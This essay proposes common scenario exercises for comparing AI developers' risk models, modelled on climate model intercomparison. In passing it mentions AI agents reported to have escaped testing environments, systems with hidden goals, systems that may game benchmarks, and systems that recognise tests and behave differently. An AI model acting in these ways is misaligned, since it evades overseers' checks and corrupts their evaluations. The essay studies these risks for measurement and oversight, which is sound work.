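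*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* proposes a system for risk estimates in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. This comparison would be fair only if the developers had modelled the same scenarios, and even that may not be enough. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that when several groups model one scenario with differently built risk models, the outputs are themselves hard to compare.

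Developers and governments have shown some interest in common methods. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting. In October, the British AI Security Institute announced in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it would work with developers on voluntary technical practices. A common scenario exercise would fit either plan.

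### One Earth, many AI systems

All climate models estimate the response of the same planet, so if one has a climate sensitivity of 1.8 °C and another 5.6 °C, at least one must be wrong. AI developers assess different systems, so two of them may report very different risks and both be right. The difference between their reports can come from the systems' actual risks, the developers' methods, or both, and a common scenario alone cannot show how much comes from each.

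Suppose the developer of system X uses risk model A and reports that X adds $20 million of expected harm a year. The developer of system Y uses risk model B and reports $100 million for Y. To find out why the figures differ, each developer also applies its risk model to the other's system, in what statisticians call a crossed design.

| Added harm per year | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model A | $20 million (reported) | $40 million |
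| Risk model B | $50 million | $100 million (reported) |

Under both risk models, the estimated risk from Y is twice that from X, and for both systems, risk model B's estimate is 2.5 times risk model A's. The fivefold gap between the two reports is therefore a twofold difference between the systems multiplied by a 2.5-fold difference between the methods.

Without the extra estimates, readers could even get the order of the systems wrong. If X's developer had used risk model B and Y's developer risk model A, they would have reported $50 million and $40 million respectively. X would have looked slightly more dangerous, although Y is twice as dangerous as X under both risk models.

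In practice, the effects of the system and the method may not simply multiply. Suppose that only Y can complete a certain late stage of an attack, and that only risk model B includes this stage. Risk model B might then give $300 million for Y, with the other three figures unchanged. The two reports would now differ 15-fold. Y would be twice as dangerous as X under risk model A and six times as dangerous under B, while the methods would differ 2.5-fold for X and 7.5-fold for Y. No single pair of numbers could then show how much of the gap comes from the systems and how much from the methods. Climate models can similarly agree under one emissions scenario and differ under another. An analyst should publish all four estimates, because the unusually high estimate for Y under risk model B would lead readers to the stage that risk model A omits.

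The number of estimates in a full crossed design grows quickly. Eight developers would need 64 estimates and access to each other's systems. In a smaller version, each developer assesses its own system and one common system, which takes 16 estimates. If risk model A gives $10 million for the common system and risk model B gives $25 million, an analyst can divide the $100 million report from model B by 2.5 and compare the resulting $40 million with the other developer's $20 million.

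This shortcut works only if the common system resembles the ones under assessment. If the common system gives an attacker little help, all the risk models may produce similar low figures for it and still differ widely on stronger systems. Organisers should therefore choose a capable system, preferably one that anyone can download, so that no developer has to give competitors access to its own.

Testing is a third source of difference, as government institutes found in their joint tests. Developers could therefore assess the common system twice, first using a fixed set of test scores and then using results from tests they run themselves. Suppose risk models A and B give estimates of $20 million and $50 million with the fixed scores, but $20 million and $80 million when each developer does its own testing. The risk models account for a factor of 2.5 of the gap between the estimates, and testing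 for a further factor of 1.6.

### Risks that do not add up

Carbon dioxide emissions from different countries add up, but the harms from different AI systems do not simply add up. In the example, the harm under risk model A is $20 million for X and $40 million for Y when each is the only AI system available. If both are on the market, most attackers will probably choose Y, and the total will be closer to $40 million than to $60 million. The developer of X could then report an added harm of $20 million compared with a world without AI, or almost nothing compared with a world that already has Y.

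The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) leaves open whether developers should measure risk against a baseline that moves with the market or a fixed one. A moving baseline can hide growth in total risk, but a fixed one could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. In a common exercise, developers could report both figures.

AI risk models also rest on weaker foundations than climate models. Engineers can assess a power network by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that nobody can break a modern AI system into parts like this. They compare assessing one to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Researchers can often trace a disagreement between climate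 models to an equation for clouds, but a disagreement between AI risk models will often result from two experts' different opinions about the same probability. Finding the disputed probability is still useful, because researchers then know which experiment to run next.

### A minimal protocol

The climate experiments suggest seven elements for a first exercise:

| Element | What developers would do | Reason |
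|---|---|---|
| No-AI control | Estimate the harm in a world where attackers have no AI | Separates disagreement about the AI system from disagreement about the world without it |
| Artificial cases | Assess an imaginary AI system that fails every test and one that passes every test | Exposes faults and differences that realistic cases can hide |
| Full scenarios | Assess two or three scenarios each for misuse and loss of control | Risk models that agree on one scenario may disagree on another |
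| Fixed inputs | Use the same attackers, budgets, defences, permissions and period | Removes differences in assumptions about the world |
| Intermediate outputs | Report every main factor as well as the total | Shows where estimates differ, even if the totals match |
| Retrospective tests | Apply the risk model to past incidents, using only what people knew beforehand | Provides a check against real events |
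| Version date | Label each result with the version of the scenarios | Prevents comparisons between different versions |

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) compares the same warehouse and delivery operation with no AI, some AI and full AI, so that any change in losses comes from the AI. Misuse scenarios could use the same comparison, but data for the no-AI control are getting harder to find. Jackson and colleagues expect that attackers will soon use AI in so many inconspicuous ways that nobody will be able to observe attacks made without it. Organisers should therefore base the control on a fixed period, such as the year before capable chatbots became widely available, and collect the data now.

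Loss-of-control scenarios need a different kind of comparison case, because loss of control cannot occur without an AI system. The comparison could be an older AI system with the same task and permissions. It could also be a human contractor in the same position, since companies have some records of employees who broke into systems or ignored instructions.

An imaginary AI system that fails every test should add no harm, so each developer's result should match its control. This would catch faults like the narrowed ranges in SaferAI's study, which made AI appear to reduce harm. A second imaginary system, which passes every test, would make differences between the risk models easy to see, as a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide does for climate models. Both cases need only a list of invented test scores, so they reveal no secrets and can stay the same for years.

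For loss of control, organisers could add a case in which the AI system is assumed to have a hidden goal. If developers agree on this case but disagree on the full scenario, they must disagree about how likely such a goal is, not about how well their monitoring would work.

A common set of full scenarios should include the different ways in which AI helps attackers, as Murray and colleagues make sure theirs do. AI can make an attacker more skilled, let the attacker do more in the same time, or make a new kind of attack possible. There is little existing material to start from. Stelling and colleagues found that only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways, and that no company had published probability or severity scores for the risks it had identified. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most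 organisations do not even list misuse scenarios systematically.

Any short list of scenarios will leave out something important. Wisakanto and colleagues work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, asking what harm each could cause, rather than starting from familiar scenarios. Each developer could use this method to add one scenario of its own, much as American banks each chose a disaster relevant to their own loans. The results of these extra scenarios would not be comparable, but the best scenarios could enter the common set in the next version.

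The Frontier Model Forum already advises developers to state their assumptions, such as the tools and resources an attack requires and the weaknesses it exploits. In a common exercise, all companies would use the same assumptions instead of each choosing its own.

When the organisers fix an input, the estimates leave out uncertainty about it. If they tell every developer to assume 100 criminal groups, for example, no estimate reflects the possibility that there are 300. Climate modellers face the same problem when they prescribe carbon dioxide concentrations, and they deal with it by running one scenario both with prescribed concentrations and with concentrations calculated from emissions. AI developers could likewise make two estimates for one scenario, one with the prescribed number of groups and one with the number they consider most likely.

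*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends dividing the path to harm into discrete, measurable steps. Developers can build their risk models differently, but they have to report some of the same intermediate quantities. For misuse, these could be the number of attempts a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. For loss of control, they could be the chances that the AI system tries to do something forbidden, that it succeeds, and that people stop it before it does harm.

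The list of factors should be short. Jackson and colleagues note that five factors form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and that in any pair one factor may depend on the other. Most current risk models ignore such dependence. With three or four factors, organisers could ask about it for every pair.

Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimates in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because nobody has the failure records to support precise figures. But if the boundaries are $10 million and $100 million, an estimate of $11 million falls into the same band as $90 million and a different band from $9 million. Developers should therefore also submit a range of values, even if the published summary shows only bands.

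Loss-of-control estimates can now be tested against more than one past incident. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) refers to loss-of-control incidents over the previous six months. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé mention AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google that escaped their testing environments. Organisers could ask each of these four developers to assess incidents at the other three, because it has had less opportunity to fit its risk model to those outcomes.

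Misuse has a longer record, but the data are poor. Jackson and colleagues report that sources differ widely on how much damage an attack caused. Incident records also seldom give details of the AI tools involved, and it is often hard to separate AI's contribution to an attack from that of the people behind it.

CFG's scenarios took eight months, and the team had to revise them during that time because AI kept changing. A common set would go out of date at least as fast, so each version should carry a date. With each new version, developers should assess at least one AI system under both the old and the new scenarios. If the estimate for that unchanged system rises from $20 million to $30 million, a similar rise for a newly released system does not show that it is more dangerous than its predecessor.

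### Objections that matter more for misuse

Publishing a climate projection does not change how carbon dioxide behaves, but criminals may change their targets when companies improve their defences. No fixed scenario can predict this, but organisers can write a second version in which attackers switch to a new method after, say, three months. All developers would then estimate the harm under the same response. Their estimates would be conditional on that response, just as climate projections are conditional on what governments do about emissions. Adaptation by criminals is therefore a more serious problem for forecasting harm than for comparing developers.

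Loss of control may be a harder version of the same problem. An AI system can find ways to fail that the scenario left out, and it could do so within a single test, while criminals usually take longer to change their methods.

Publishing a scenario could also help an attacker. A detailed account of a biological attack might be dangerous in itself, and the intermediate outputs would add to the danger by showing which stage AI helps with most. Mengesha suggests that the scenario library could be broadly accessible while the responses stay restricted. For biological weapons, organisers would probably have to restrict the stages too, and publish only the type of attacker, the outcome and the total estimate. Outsiders could then see that two developers disagree, but would have to rely on evaluators with access to explain why.

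Restrictions would matter less for phishing or ransomware, because criminals already know the stages of these attacks. This supports starting with cyberattacks, for which detailed risk models already exist. Choong and colleagues argue that even intelligence agencies and hospitals should be able to share their general scenarios and methods without revealing sensitive data or results.

### Objections that matter more for loss of control

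AI researchers have few outcomes to check their estimates against, and none for a severe loss of control. Climate scientists have large datasets and complex models, whereas AI research lacks widely accepted methods for long-term forecasting, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

A common scenario exercise can show where risk models disagree without showing which is right, as happened with clouds in climate models. Developers could check their risk models against some smaller outcomes, such as how often an AI system tries to get past a restriction in 10,000 runs, but a model that predicts these well may still be wrong about a catastrophe.

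Régis and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from the lack of evidence. They describe a guide that suggests governments focus less on predicting probabilities and more on reducing society's vulnerabilities and limiting the spread of harm. This is good advice when two honest estimates differ a thousandfold. Common scenarios would still be useful, because developers and governments can compare their plans for the same event without agreeing on its probability, as in Mengesha's registry.

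Trade secrets are also a bigger obstacle for loss of control. Outsiders can test how much a publicly available AI system helps an attacker. To judge whether a developer could lose control of a system inside its own company, they need to know what the system has permission to do, how many copies are running and how well the monitoring works. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* offers a single reporting standard for such risks, meant to satisfy three sets of rules. A regulator or an independent evaluator could collect these reports and publish only the comparison, as bank supervisors did. The common AI system helps here too, because a developer can reveal how its risk model works without revealing anything about its products.

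AI systems change within months, whereas a phase of CMIP takes years. For misuse this is manageable, because an analyst can enter a new system's test scores into an existing risk model, as long as the tests remain difficult. If every new system solves every task, the risk model gives them all the same result. For loss of control, earlier evidence may no longer apply, because a new round of training can change how a system behaves. A developer that found no hidden goals in one system has to look again in the next. The exercise would therefore be more useful for comparing risk models, which change more slowly, than for ranking the latest systems.

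Developers might also prepare for the scenarios. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the AI systems to game the benchmarks. Organisers can publish the scenario and keep some test cases secret. If a system fails in 2 per cent of the public cases and 10 per cent of the secret ones, the developer has probably prepared for the public cases, deliberately or not.

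A developer that prepares for a published misuse scenario by strengthening its safeguards may prevent a real attack of that kind. Secret cases also work fairly well for misuse, because evaluators usually want to know whether a system can do something, and it cannot rely on a memorised answer to a case it has never seen. They work less well for loss of control, because a system may recognise that it is being tested even if the case is new to it. Evaluators would need cases that the system cannot distinguish from ordinary work, and these become harder to write as systems improve.

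### When the estimates agree

Suppose that eight developers assess the common AI system and all report estimates between $20 million and $30 million. Their agreement would be reassuring if they had reached it independently, but a common exercise makes that less likely, because everyone uses the same scenario and may also use the same benchmarks, the same few experts or the same AI system in place of experts. If the scenario omits an important route to harm, all eight estimates will be too low. Climate models also share errors, but observations have exposed some of them. A shared error in estimates of loss of control could remain hidden until a disaster.

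Organisers can reduce the problem by including risk models of different kinds. SaferAI's method multiplies factors that it mostly treats as independent. Jackson and colleagues also describe a method based on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability for each combination. These networks can represent attacks in which success at one stage makes success at the next more likely. If both methods give about the same total, assuming independence probably did not distort the result much.

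That agreement would provide no evidence about a cause that both methods leave out. For example, a standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it cannot represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. SaferAI's calculation also leaves out these responses. To find out whether they matter, at least one developer would have to simulate both sides over time.
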